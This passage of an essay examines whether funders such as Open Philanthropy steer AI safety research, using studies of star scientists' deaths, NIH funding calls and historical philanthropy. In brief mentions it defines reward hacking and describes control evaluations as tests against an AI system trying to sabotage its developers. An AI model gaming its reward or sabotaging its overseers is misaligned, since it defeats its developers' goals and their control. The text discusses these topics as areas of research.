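Azoulay and his co-authors wanted to study collaboration, among other things, so they could not use it to decide which papers belonged to a star's field. They took every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, which in the life sciences means the head of the laboratory. A PubMed algorithm then found papers with similar titles, abstracts and keywords. It found 72 for a 1998 paper on yeast spore formation by Ira Herskowitz, a San Francisco biologist who died in 2003. The researchers counted each cluster of similar papers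 as one subfield, which gave 3,076 subfields for the 452 stars.

The comparison group consisted of 31,142 subfields whose stars had lived. Herskowitz's paper had ten matches from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and senior authors of about his age. One was a study of how the hepatitis C virus multiplies in patients. The design, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in subfields that lost a star and subtracts the change in those that did not. In the fitted model, the expected number of articles in a subfield in a given year is

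exp(*a* × After + *b* × After × Died + …)

After is 1 in the years following the star's death and 0 before it. For a comparison subfield, the date is that of the death in the subfield it matches. Died is 1 for subfields that lost their star. The dots stand for the subfield's usual level of activity, its age and the calendar year. The effect of the death is *b*, and *e*ᵇ − 1 converts it to a percentage.

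Articles by people who had never written a paper with the star rose by 8.6 per cent (*b* = 0.082), while articles by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent. NIH awards followed the same pattern, rising 12 per cent for non-collaborators and falling 23 per cent for collaborators. Both effects grew over time, and after five years the non-collaborators' additional articles had fully offset the collaborators' decline. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had followed parallel trends.

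Most of the additional authors had done little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its existing literature. The number of these papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

The newcomers' total output stayed the same, so they must have dropped other work to enter the subfield. They changed their agendas because one person had gone, although their main funder had not changed.

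Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders more likely stayed away because they did not want to challenge such a prominent scientist than because the star blocked them by controlling grants and journals. The increase in outsiders' papers after a star's death was larger where the star had been more eminent. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that score applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results.

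After the star's death, collaborators could still have kept outsiders out of the field, either because they controlled the resources or because they formed a closed circle. To examine this, the study split the subfields at the median of several measures. The table shows, for each half, the change in non-collaborators' articles after a death. The third row and those below it cover only the more highly cited stars.

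| Measure used for the split | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +3.7% | +13.3% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1.4% | +17.6% |
| How similar the subfield's papers are | +22.4% | +6.9% |
| Share of references to papers inside the subfield | +17.5% | +10.1% |
| How often co-authors also write with each other's co-authors | +13.8% | +6.6% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | +15.8% | +9.0% |
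| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14.3% | −7.5% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH money | +19.0% | +8.8% |

Outsiders entered less where the subfield was more closed, by all three measures, and where collaborators had more control over money and journals. The study calls the evidence on closeness tentative because the differences were not statistically significant. The most striking result, a 7.5 per cent fall where collaborators sat on NIH panels, comes from few subfields, and its plausible range runs from a fall of 23 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent.

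These splits are also weaker evidence than the main result, and more data would not fix that, because dates of death are close to random while subfields were not randomly assigned to be close-knit. Members of a close-knit subfield may also have risen onto the grant panels, in which case the rows on closeness and the rows on resources describe the same subfields. The deaths show that a star's presence kept people out, but the evidence on whether money or close ties kept them out afterwards is only correlational.

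AI safety has no comparable series of deaths to study, and a few would not be enough. Even with 452 deaths, the estimated 8.6 per cent rise has a margin of error from about 3 to 15 per cent. If AI safety topics varied as much as medical ones, the margin for an estimate from five deaths would range from a 37 per cent fall to an 86 per cent rise. Prominent people leave the field's organisations more often than they die, but they choose when to leave, often because of how they think the field is changing.

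The count used to rule out direct control by the medical stars would probably also come out differently for AI safety, since leading researchers such as Amodei and Christiano have advised funders. When someone in such a position leaves, the field loses a source of ideas and a source of advice about grants at the same time.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to other sciences, particularly those that need expensive shared equipment, where they expect insiders to take over the field. They also point out that gatekeeping may help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions. That would make the convergence of AI safety agendas less worrying but would not explain it.

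### The price of changing a scientist's topic

A funder that wants different research can offer to pay for it. The NIH awards most of its grants through open competitions, in which scientists propose whatever they like within the agency's broad mission. It also issues requests for applications, which are public calls that set money aside for specific topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction.

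Anyone comparing research before and after a funding call needs to know why the funder issued it. If officials choose a topic because scientists are already excited about it, many scientists will apply without having changed their plans. NIH staff told Myers that they mostly used calls to fill gaps, areas in which the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one purpose was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Because scientists had been avoiding the work these calls were meant to fund, their response would make them look less willing to change topics than they are.

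Political pressure pushes the other way, because members of Congress regularly ask for research on particular diseases, partly in response to patient groups. Earlier research found that this lobbying tends to favour diseases with good scientific opportunities. But a funding call rarely follows one such request closely. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call on dangerous pathogens.

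The data covered roughly 140,000 scientists who could have applied. Pairing each of them with each call gave 20.2 million pairs, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers used the PubMed algorithm to measure how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier publications. Then he estimated an equation of this form:

chance of applying = *m* × money + *s* × similarity − *r* × expected rivals + other factors

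The other factors include fixed differences between scientists, such as how inclined they are to answer funding calls in general. Money and similarity are both measured in standard deviations, which reflect how much each typically varies, so *m* and *s* can be compared.

A bigger sum leads scientists to expect more rivals, which puts them off, so leaving expected rivals out makes money look less attractive than it is. Counting the people who actually applied does not work either, because anything unrecorded that makes a call attractive draws everybody in at once, a difficulty related to the reflection problem. Myers instead predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and the scientist's similarity to it, then estimated the competition each scientist expected by adding up the predictions for everyone else. The method assumes that how well a call suits one scientist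 affects the others only by making that scientist more likely to compete.

In one version of the estimates, a standard deviation more money raised the chance of applying by 4.1 in 10,000, and a standard deviation more similarity raised it by 17.5 in 10,000. The average chance was 5.5 in 10,000. The effect of similarity was a little over four times that of money, and in other versions that use the same units the ratio lies between about three and nine. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity mattered about a hundred times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

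A further comparison is between the sizes of targeted and open awards. If changing topic had no drawbacks, scientists would move to whichever competition paid better until a typical applicant could expect the same from either. A lasting gap in favour of targeted calls would therefore measure how much extra money scientists need to change topic. Targeted awards were about 9 per cent larger than open ones in the same research area and year, and 22 per cent larger than open awards to the same scientists. But what an applicant can expect also depends on the chance of winning. Scientists may also like or dislike targeted calls for reasons unrelated to the topic, in which case the gap would reflect that preference as well as the drawbacks of changing topic.

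Myers concluded that shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation requires about four times as much expected funding. The 2018 version of the paper put this at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a short distance, as Myers illustrates with virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project for them would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a project one standard deviation closer to their work would be a dengue vaccine trial, both also in rhesus monkeys. By his estimates, the virologists would need the fourfold increase to prefer the average project to the dengue trial. As reasons for this reluctance, he mentions that a piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000 and that expertise, preferences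 and colleagues tie scientists to a topic.

If AI safety researchers were as hard to move to new topics, funders could do little to steer them and would have to exert most of their influence by selecting whom to support. A call for interpretability proposals would mainly attract people who already worked on interpretability or something close to it. A few extra grants could help those people stay in the field and train students, but would lead almost nobody else to switch to interpretability.

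Getting AI safety researchers to change topics probably costs less. Someone going from interpretability to dangerous-capability evaluations needs computing time and new colleagues, but usually not a new laboratory. Many are early in their careers, and a student with no publications has no established direction to leave. They also have fewer places to go if they dislike the topics that Coefficient Giving names, because so much of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient, whereas scientists who disliked an NIH call could turn to the agency's much larger open competitions. The fourfold figure is best treated as evidence that established scientists resist changing direction, rather than as an estimate for a young field.

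Myers was able to separate the effect of money from that of existing interests by using a dated funding call and records of the people who could have answered it and did not. In AI safety, Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the American government's AI Forge programme have all published lists of topics they would fund, but none offers outsiders comparable records of who was eligible, what those people had been working on and who chose not to apply. Coefficient's 2025 call is also a poor match for an NIH call that fills a gap. According to Berger, it followed a change in what was tractable, so the topics might have grown without it, and a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect.

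Even the NIH files are limited evidence, because the study compares a scientist's earlier papers with calls and new proposals, and a proposal only describes planned work. Some applicants may describe old plans in the funder's vocabulary. This matters for AI safety because a label such as "interpretability" or "control" can cover a wide range of work, so an applicant can use it without adopting the funder's agenda.

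Myers also used how close applicants came to the funding threshold to estimate what the grants produced, and found that targeted calls may more than repay their additional cost because they attract more productive scientists. In the 2018 abstract, Myers had judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

### Rockefeller money and the social sciences

In 1983 and 1984, Donald Fisher and Martin Bulmer debated in the journal *Sociology* a case whose social setting was much closer to that of AI safety. A few wealthy donors had funded a young discipline, and the people who distributed the money mixed with those who received it.

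Large philanthropic foundations were then quite new. In an article on their history, Bulmer dates their arrival to between 1901 and 1913, beginning with the Rockefeller Institute of Medical Research and the Carnegie Institution of Washington. John D. Rockefeller and his son also set up the Rockefeller Foundation and the Laura Spelman Rockefeller Memorial, which became major supporters of social science during the 1920s. Beardsley Ruml, a young psychologist, took charge of the Memorial in 1922.

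Fisher thought the foundations had used their money to spread the outlook of the class that owned it. His 1983 article relied on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's concept of hegemony, meaning a ruling group's power to make its own view of society seem like common sense. Fisher had already argued in 1980 that American philanthropy helped reproduce a conservative ideology in British social science. His case rested on who controlled the foundations and which kinds of work prospered under them.

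Bulmer came to the question through his history of the Chicago school of sociology, which drew on archives and the memories of people who had been there. According to *Bulmer and the Historical Sensibility*, he thought the Memorial's aims were mainly scientific and its leaders were trying to improve the quality of research. On this view, Ruml and the academics already agreed that social science should become more empirical, and the grants let them act on it. Bulmer's reply to Fisher appeared in 1984, and Fisher answered in the same volume.

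The Memorial's papers are strong evidence for Bulmer on what the officers believed they were doing. In a 1922 memorandum, Ruml told the trustees that people working for social welfare lacked knowledge that only the social sciences could provide. Two years later the Memorial adopted principles under which it would not try to influence findings by choosing researchers' problems or methods for them.

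The officers' correspondence counts for less against Fisher's theory, which does not depend on the officers being insincere. Hegemony works best through people who see their outlook as plain good sense. An officer who sincerely wanted better science, and took that to mean surveys and statistics, would write the same memorandum whether Bulmer or Fisher was right. We would also expect grants to empirically minded professors under either account. The dispute was in effect an identification problem, and more of the same correspondence would not have settled it.

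The officers also knew that critics might read their papers. In *Rockefeller Philanthropy and the Development of the Social Sciences, 1913-1933*, Seim presents the methods that the two Rockefeller organisations developed for requesting proposals and deciding on grants as protection against the accusation that Rockefeller giving was not broadly altruistic. The risk of this accusation gave staff a reason to keep any political aims out of the record, but also a reason not to have such aims, since the rules may really have restrained them. The absence of politics from the files is therefore only weak evidence for Bulmer's view.

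France offers a more telling case. *La Fondation Rockefeller et les sciences sociales en France, 1925-1940* describes how the Rockefeller Foundation encouraged the sociologist Marcel Mauss to draw up a vast plan for the social sciences, then rejected it and built up research centres in stages. By the end of the 1930s, French sociology gave more priority to empirical research, which the article attributes to the themes and methods the foundation had recommended. An existing consensus cannot fully explain this change, since the foundation and a central figure in the field wanted different things. Still, younger French sociologists may have been turning to empirical work on their own, and the foundation may have disliked the scale or cost of Mauss's plan more than its ideas.

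To separate influence from shared outlook in the American dispute, historians would have needed cases of open disagreement followed by a grant, and the Memorial's friendly relations with its academics made such cases hard to find. A historian of AI safety would face the same difficulty even with every email from Open Philanthropy's files. Letters in which Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano agreed with each other, however candid, would leave the historian as unable to tell the two explanations apart as Bulmer and Fisher were. The useful files would be about people who, like Mauss, had a different plan and proposed it to the funder.

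### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Megan Ming Francis, a political scientist, believes she has found such a disagreement in the history of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). In the early twentieth century, the organisation campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. After 1930 it turned increasingly to fighting school segregation, which eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against the practice. Historians have written at length about how the lawyers won, but much less about why the NAACP chose education.

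Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), gives much of the responsibility for the NAACP's turn towards education to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Using letters between the two organisations, she argues that the NAACP wanted support for its work against racial violence and that the fund used its financial leverage to redirect it. She calls this "movement capture".

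The letters matter because they date from before the main grant. If a historian knew only that the Garland Fund favoured a legal campaign on education and that the NAACP then ran one, the two groups could simply have agreed, as Bulmer thought Ruml and the professors did. If the letters show the NAACP asking for one thing and the fund insisting on another, a shared outlook explains what the NAACP did next much less well. This would be steering rather than selection, since the same organisation changed its agenda.

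But the Garland Fund and the NAACP were less separate than that description suggests. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP's staff during the 1920s, also sat on the fund's board. Some of the fund's apparent preferences may therefore have come from inside the NAACP, and the NAACP's leaders may have used the fund to win an argument among themselves. Letters asking for money are also part of a negotiation, so an applicant may insist on an old programme because it needs funding, while being willing to start a new one.

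Events could also have moved the NAACP towards lawsuits. A federal anti-lynching bill had failed in the Senate in 1922, while the organisation had won some important court cases, and those experiences might have led it to choose lawsuits whoever was paying. It still lobbied hard for another federal anti-lynching bill during the 1930s, so the fund's money may have added a campaign and changed the balance between the two without ending the older one. The fund approved $100,000 for the legal campaign in 1930 but paid only part of it as the Depression reduced its assets. The NAACP continued its work on education anyway, but its lawyers may have adopted the goal themselves by then, so the fund could still have been important at the start.

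The most valuable part of Francis's evidence is still its record of what the grantee wanted before the outcome was settled. But the letters are better evidence of the direction of pressure than of its size. To say how far the fund changed the NAACP's agenda, we would have to know what the organisation would have done about schools with money from someone else.

For AI safety, the equivalent would be an applicant's first proposal, the funder's comments on it and the version that won the grant. Many such exchanges must exist, but they are private, and Francis was writing nearly ninety years after the ones she studied. The closest published example is Open Philanthropy's account of its 2017 grant to OpenAI, which says that Open Philanthropy proposed a larger partnership than OpenAI had asked for. That difference is more than the American Rockefeller papers revealed. Unlike Francis, though, readers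 have only the funder's side, written for publication after the two had agreed.

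## The order of events: who held the priorities first

Outsiders can't see the private exchanges between AI safety's funders and applicants, but they can use dated posts, papers and grant pages to investigate who held a priority first. The order matters because a researcher cannot have taken a view from a funder who did not yet hold it. The community believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that people should already be working on the problem, many years before the funders did. The order is less clear for particular agendas.

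### How Karnofsky changed his mind

MIRI opened in 2000, and by 2001 its staff were writing in depth about how to give a machine human values, as Open Philanthropy later acknowledged. LessWrong followed in 2009. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, and did not fund AI safety research until 2015.

Karnofsky heard about MIRI's ideas in 2007 from people who would later belong to the effective altruism movement. Writing for GiveWell (2010), he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI but did not consider MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why in a post on LessWrong. MIRI hoped to develop a theory of how to give a very powerful machine goals that match human ones. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred brilliant people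 had checked the theory, because nobody could test it before staking everything on it. He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent that carries out its own plans. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it shows the best route and leaves the driver to decide what to do. He expected advanced AI to be able to work the same way. He concluded that withholding money from MIRI would probably serve its mission better than donating.

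By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to believe that the risk was real. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016), he said the main reason was how experts outside the community had behaved. In 2012 he had assumed that so few of them endorsed MIRI's arguments because they had strong objections. Then he moved to San Francisco, met people who worked on machine learning, and gathered that their colleagues mostly had no specific objections and had just not taken an interest. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem, and none of the critics Karnofsky read used his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 finally convinced him. Progress in deep learning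 had also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

These dates rule out the simplest version of funder influence, in which Open Philanthropy created the field's concern about AI. The evidence is fairly strong because it does not depend on Karnofsky's memory. The posts from 2010 and 2012 show what he thought at the time.

They don't show that the community's culture persuaded him, though it clearly helped to get his attention. He enjoyed the community's style of argument, and GiveWell's followers kept asking him about MIRI. He judged his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, but otherwise saw little of the community outside work. Shared evidence explains the reasons he emphasised better than shared culture does, since anyone could read the reviews of Bostrom's book.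 But he learned much of what experts thought from friends in the field, and someone with other friends might have heard stronger objections.

Karnofsky also resolved to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had by then chosen farm animal welfare and biosecurity as priorities too, and had found that the community's enthusiasm predicted the funder's conclusions. When funder and community agreed on something new after 2016, part of the reason may be that the funder had decided to listen to the community.

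### MIRI's agenda and a sceptical funder

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarized this document on 6 September. On the same day, MIRI (2016) announced $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant so far. But Karnofsky and his colleagues had accepted MIRI's concern without accepting its research.

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five recent results in agent foundations. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah) reviewed the four results that existed in writing, with two advisers on each, and eight outside academics gave further opinions. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning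 led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion.

MIRI had its agenda before the grant and kept working on it afterward. But the funder still influenced how much agent-foundations research there was, and whether it increased or reduced that amount depends on the comparison. Without Open Philanthropy, MIRI would have had $500,000 less, in a year when it expected up to $2 million from everyone else. If Open Philanthropy's advisers had shared MIRI's outlook, MIRI would have had $1 million a year more.

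In May 2016, MIRI announced a second agenda, on the safety of systems descended from present-day machine learning. Open Philanthropy thought it might rate this work more highly than the first agenda. Going by dates alone, MIRI changed direction before Open Philanthropy paid it anything. But the two organisations had been talking for years, and MIRI's staff probably had some idea of what the funder's advisers favoured. The hope of a grant may have encouraged the change, or MIRI may have responded to the progress in deep learning that had also impressed Karnofsky.

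Open Philanthropy then became more favourable to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason for the increase was a very positive review by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher. The review covered "logical induction", a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, which was part of agent foundations, not the new agenda. The advisers remained sceptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now saw a better chance that MIRI's approach would prove extremely valuable because it was so different.

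Both grant pages mention that MIRI's values were close to Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2.65 million and lists a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" as the grant investigator. Shared culture seems to have helped MIRI get money, but it did not make the funder and the researchers agree about what to study. Anyone who explains convergence by culture alone has to explain why two organisations with such similar values disagreed about the central research question for years.

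### Advisers with an agenda of their own

The four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, had just published a different set of priorities with two co-authors. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five practical problems related to accidents in machine learning, including how to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Within days, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper in a blog post with the same title, as a guide to the research that Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He noted that four of its authors were "friends and technical advisors".

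Here the researchers published first and the funder endorsed their list. But Open Philanthropy records that Amodei and Steinhardt joined Karnofsky for a meeting with MIRI in 2013. That gave them at least three years to discuss these questions with him, and a publication date doesn't show who first raised an idea in private.

Interest in such work was already growing. The Future of Life Institute called for proposals in 2015, after Musk's gift, and Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the applications. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the $6 million available would have left a number of promising proposals unfunded, so Open Philanthropy contributed more money. Before Open Philanthropy became a major funder of the field, researchers had proposed more work than the existing donors could pay for. But some of them may have written their proposals because Musk's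 money was available, which would be influence by a different donor.

### The calls of 2021 and 2025

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy called for projects on deep learning and alignment. Beckstead and Bergal offered up to $1 million per project over two years in four research directions. The table combines the recipients named in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, with the contributors listed on Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021). Olah's name comes instead from the interpretability text itself.

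| Research direction | Contributor besides Beckstead and Bergal | Named recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Jacob Steinhardt | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | Ajeya Cotra | 7 |
| Interpretability | Chris Olah | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Owain Evans | 8 |

The interpretability text shows most clearly where a topic came from. In *Interpretability*, Bergal and Beckstead (2021) credit it to Olah, who based it on his "Circuits" research. He and his collaborators had traced how parts of an image-recognition network detect curves and other features. He estimated that people understood about 30 per cent of the neurons in one such network. The work was therefore well under way before the call. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano wrote that he was far more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years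 earlier, and gave Olah much of the credit.

Olah's approach became a set of conditions for getting a grant. Open Philanthropy wanted projects to translate a network's parameters into algorithms that people can understand, and it preferred a rigorous account of a small part of the network to a loose account of the whole. It was open to other ideas but expected most projects to resemble Circuits. So even when a researcher had an idea first, a funder can spread that researcher's agenda to people who have never worked with them.

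The awards totaled $16.6 million, and nearly all the named recipients were university professors. Several, including David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov in interpretability, had studied related questions for years. This fits Myers's finding that targeted calls mostly attract scientists already close to the topic. The money may have changed these professors' emphasis or the projects they gave their students, but we can't tell from a list of winners.

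Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was much larger, with about $40 million to spend over five months and 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourite areas and set a high bar for three others, which it encouraged applicants to avoid if they had a choice. It had drawn up the list with its technical advisers and acknowledged a bias towards subjects its own evaluators knew.

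Most of these areas already had a literature. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), suggests many projects that would extend particular recent papers. One starred area is control evaluations, which test whether developers could use an AI system safely even if it were trying to sabotage them. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) credits the nonprofit Redwood Research with pioneering this agenda. Control research therefore began before the call, but after Open Philanthropy started funding Redwood in 2021. To learn whether a topic arose independently of a funder, an investigator has to go back to the funder's first grant to the people who developed it.

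Open Philanthropy also tried to move researchers away from some popular work. It asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool for finding the features inside a model, which work by splitting a network's activity into simpler parts. It set a high bar for foundational research on agency, which it considered more intellectually appealing than tractable, and admitted that it might not be able to tell good proposals from bad. It had similar doubts about MIRI nine years earlier. Steering is easier to detect in requests like these than in requests for popular topics, because a funder would name growing topics whether it was causing the trend or following it. Even then, researchers could have abandoned sparse autoencoders because of disappointing results rather than the funder's request.

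### Timaeus and the $160 million grant

Timaeus is a well-documented case of a research group that began without the main funder. Its founders use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach they call developmental interpretability. They had already organised a summit on the theory and alignment when they asked Manifund's donors to fund a project to test whether the approach was viable.

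Manifund (2026) records that four of its regrantors (people with a budget to give away), including the Anthropic researcher Hubinger, provided $143,000 in August 2023. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) also lists $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that autumn and grants of $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2025. Coefficient's first money came shortly before the 2025 call, since Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) dates $1.56 million of it to January. Open Philanthropy's guide to the call then listed singular learning theory among its examples of theoretical work.

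In June 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution. The following month, Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported Coefficient's grant, which was more than a thousand times the sum the regrantors had given.

Coefficient cannot have caused the agenda, because people had already worked on it for well over a year with other money. But the early donors belonged to the same community as the founders, so the case is better evidence that a small, independent source of money inside a culture can sustain an unusual idea until a large funder notices it. It is unknown whether the idea would have survived without these donors, since the founders had started before any grant, but Timaeus needed money for salaries to become an organisation.

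The $160 million also reflects more than a judgment of developmental interpretability. According to Resolution, its founding team includes Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, and others from the institute's alignment team. Coefficient described the grant as support for an organisation led by Irving. Manifund estimates that its $143,000 would have grown 53-fold if it had been an investment in a company, but the estimate comes from a fundraising appeal for which Manifund selected its most successful grants. Finding out how often the main funder takes up an agenda that others funded first would require following every research group that received a small grant in 2023, including those that closed.

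### Paying for the places where people learn

Open Philanthropy did not build the community that first brought AI risk to Karnofsky's attention. It is harder to say the same of the culture that new researchers entered after 2016. Karnofsky wrote in his account that one of the best things a philanthropist can do is support the growth of communities that share the philanthropist's values. He added that Open Philanthropy now wanted to fund the growth of effective altruism, with Beckstead in charge.

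The grants that followed covered many of the ways into the field:

- **Careers advice.** Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants to 80,000 Hours in 2018, 2019 and 2020, as well as scholarships.
- **Retraining and fellowships.** Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* (2018) records $150,000 to help programmers move into AI safety, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) shows $1 million for a single year's fellows.
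- **Technical courses.** ARENA, which teaches engineering skills for alignment work, received about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* records $737,000 for research, mentoring and open course materials on mechanistic interpretability.
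- **Forums and venues.** Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and an event venue in Berkeley, received $4.5 million in 2022 and $3 million in 2023, according to grant records that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

Someone who joined the field in 2024 could have found it through 80,000 Hours, learned the methods at ARENA and discussed them on LessWrong without ever applying to Open Philanthropy. If that person now prefers the same topics as the funder, shared culture may seem to be the reason, even though the funder's money helped produce the preference. Culture would then be partly a means by which funding influences research. For researchers who arrived before 2016, culture can owe much less to Open Philanthropy, though MIRI had other donors from its early years.

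The funder does not deserve credit for all of the later culture either, since LessWrong and 80,000 Hours existed before these grants and might have found other donors. Some of what the funder paid for, such as rented conference rooms, also has little to do with any one agenda, whereas a course on mechanistic interpretability teaches a particular set of methods. If funders passed on their research priorities through infrastructure, the effect should be stronger among people who took courses than among those who only used the forum. Testing this would require knowing what both groups had wanted to study beforehand.

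### Why coming first proves little

Researchers can respond to a grant program before it awards any money. Open Philanthropy posted a draft of its 2021 call for proposals on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, in August, published the final call in October and made the awards the following April. Anyone who read the draft had eight months to begin work on a named topic before the first grant. In the comments on the draft, one reader reported writing a page and a half that morning to fit the interpretability or truthfulness direction. The reader had already been thinking about the idea for some time, so the call may have changed only how it was presented. But if the draft had prompted the work, a timeline of papers and grants would still show the researcher starting work before the grant was made.

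A funder's call can include researchers' ideas as well as its own. Advisers such as Olah wrote the topic descriptions for Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and researchers had much more influence at that stage than after the draft was circulated. When Open Philanthropy (2021) shared the draft on the forum, it said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions but welcomed other changes. In the final version, the limit had risen from $750,000 to $1 million and the deadline had moved from 1 December to 10 January. Open Philanthropy (2025) posted its guide on the same forum and asked for comments on its priorities after the call had opened, so the comments could affect later calls but not the list applicants already had.

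An idea's predating its funding is not evidence against selection by funders, since nearly all of a field's ideas are older than the grants that support them. MIRI's early start shows that Open Philanthropy did not invent agent foundations, but it cannot explain why other agendas later grew so much faster, as publication counts suggest they did.

### Comparing named and unnamed topics

A more useful test would compare topics before and after a call. The 2025 call suits this because Open Philanthropy ranked its own list. An investigator could count papers on the eight areas it favoured, the ten ordinary areas, the three with a high bar, and safety topics the call left out. If the call redirected research, the number of papers on the favoured areas should have grown faster, relative to the other topics, after the call than before it. Azoulay and colleagues used the same design to study the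 deaths of star scientists.

The comparison must include growth before the call. Suppose papers on the favourites rose from 200 to 300 in the year before the call and to 480 in the year after, while papers on the ordinary areas rose from 200 to 240 and then to 300. The favourites grew by 50 per cent before the call and 60 per cent after it, and the ordinary areas by 20 and then 25 per cent. The gap in growth therefore widened from 30 to 35 percentage points. At most 5 points could plausibly be an effect of the call, but an investigator who looked only at the later year would attribute all 35 to it.

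The comparison can also overstate the effect when researchers move between topics. If 20 papers that would have been about ordinary areas are about favourites instead, the favourites gain 20 and the comparison group loses 20, so the comparison shows a difference of 40 although only 20 papers moved. Including safety topics far from anything on the list would help to reveal this error, as long as researchers in those topics had not moved as well.

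The timing of any change would also be informative. Applications closed in mid-April 2025, and Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of each application. The grants could hardly have led to many papers before the autumn, so a jump in the spring would suggest that people had anticipated them or were reacting to something else. An investigator could then follow individual authors. Established researchers changing topic would point to steering, while grantees publishing more on topics they already studied would point to selection. A paper would count as a change of topic only if it had different methods or experiments as well as a new label.

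Even a carefully measured jump in papers might only reflect the advisers' skill at predicting which topics were about to grow. One of their favourite topics was hidden meanings in the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Models that reason at length were spreading quickly when the call appeared, and papers about them would have multiplied whoever funded the work. The best comparison group would be topics that almost made the list, but only Open Philanthropy's internal drafts could identify them.

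Nobody appears to have published this test for either the 2021 or the 2025 call. Roytburg and Miller's collection of papers could provide some of the data, but they did not sort the papers by the calls' topics. The collection also ends in 2025, before most grants from the later call could have led to conference papers.

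## Comparing researchers who differ in funder, in community, or in both

Dates can show who held a view first, but not what a researcher would have studied with a different funder or community. One way to investigate that is to compare researchers who already differ in these respects. Company safety teams include many people from the effective altruist and rationalist communities, but their employers pay them. Many professors take Coefficient Giving's money without belonging to either community. Government programmes and Chinese laboratories mostly lack ties to both the funder and the communities.

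The table shows what each group would work on if only one explanation were true. "Favoured topics" are those that Coefficient has asked researchers to study, such as interpretability and control.

| Researchers | Examples | Funder influence | Shared culture | Common evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
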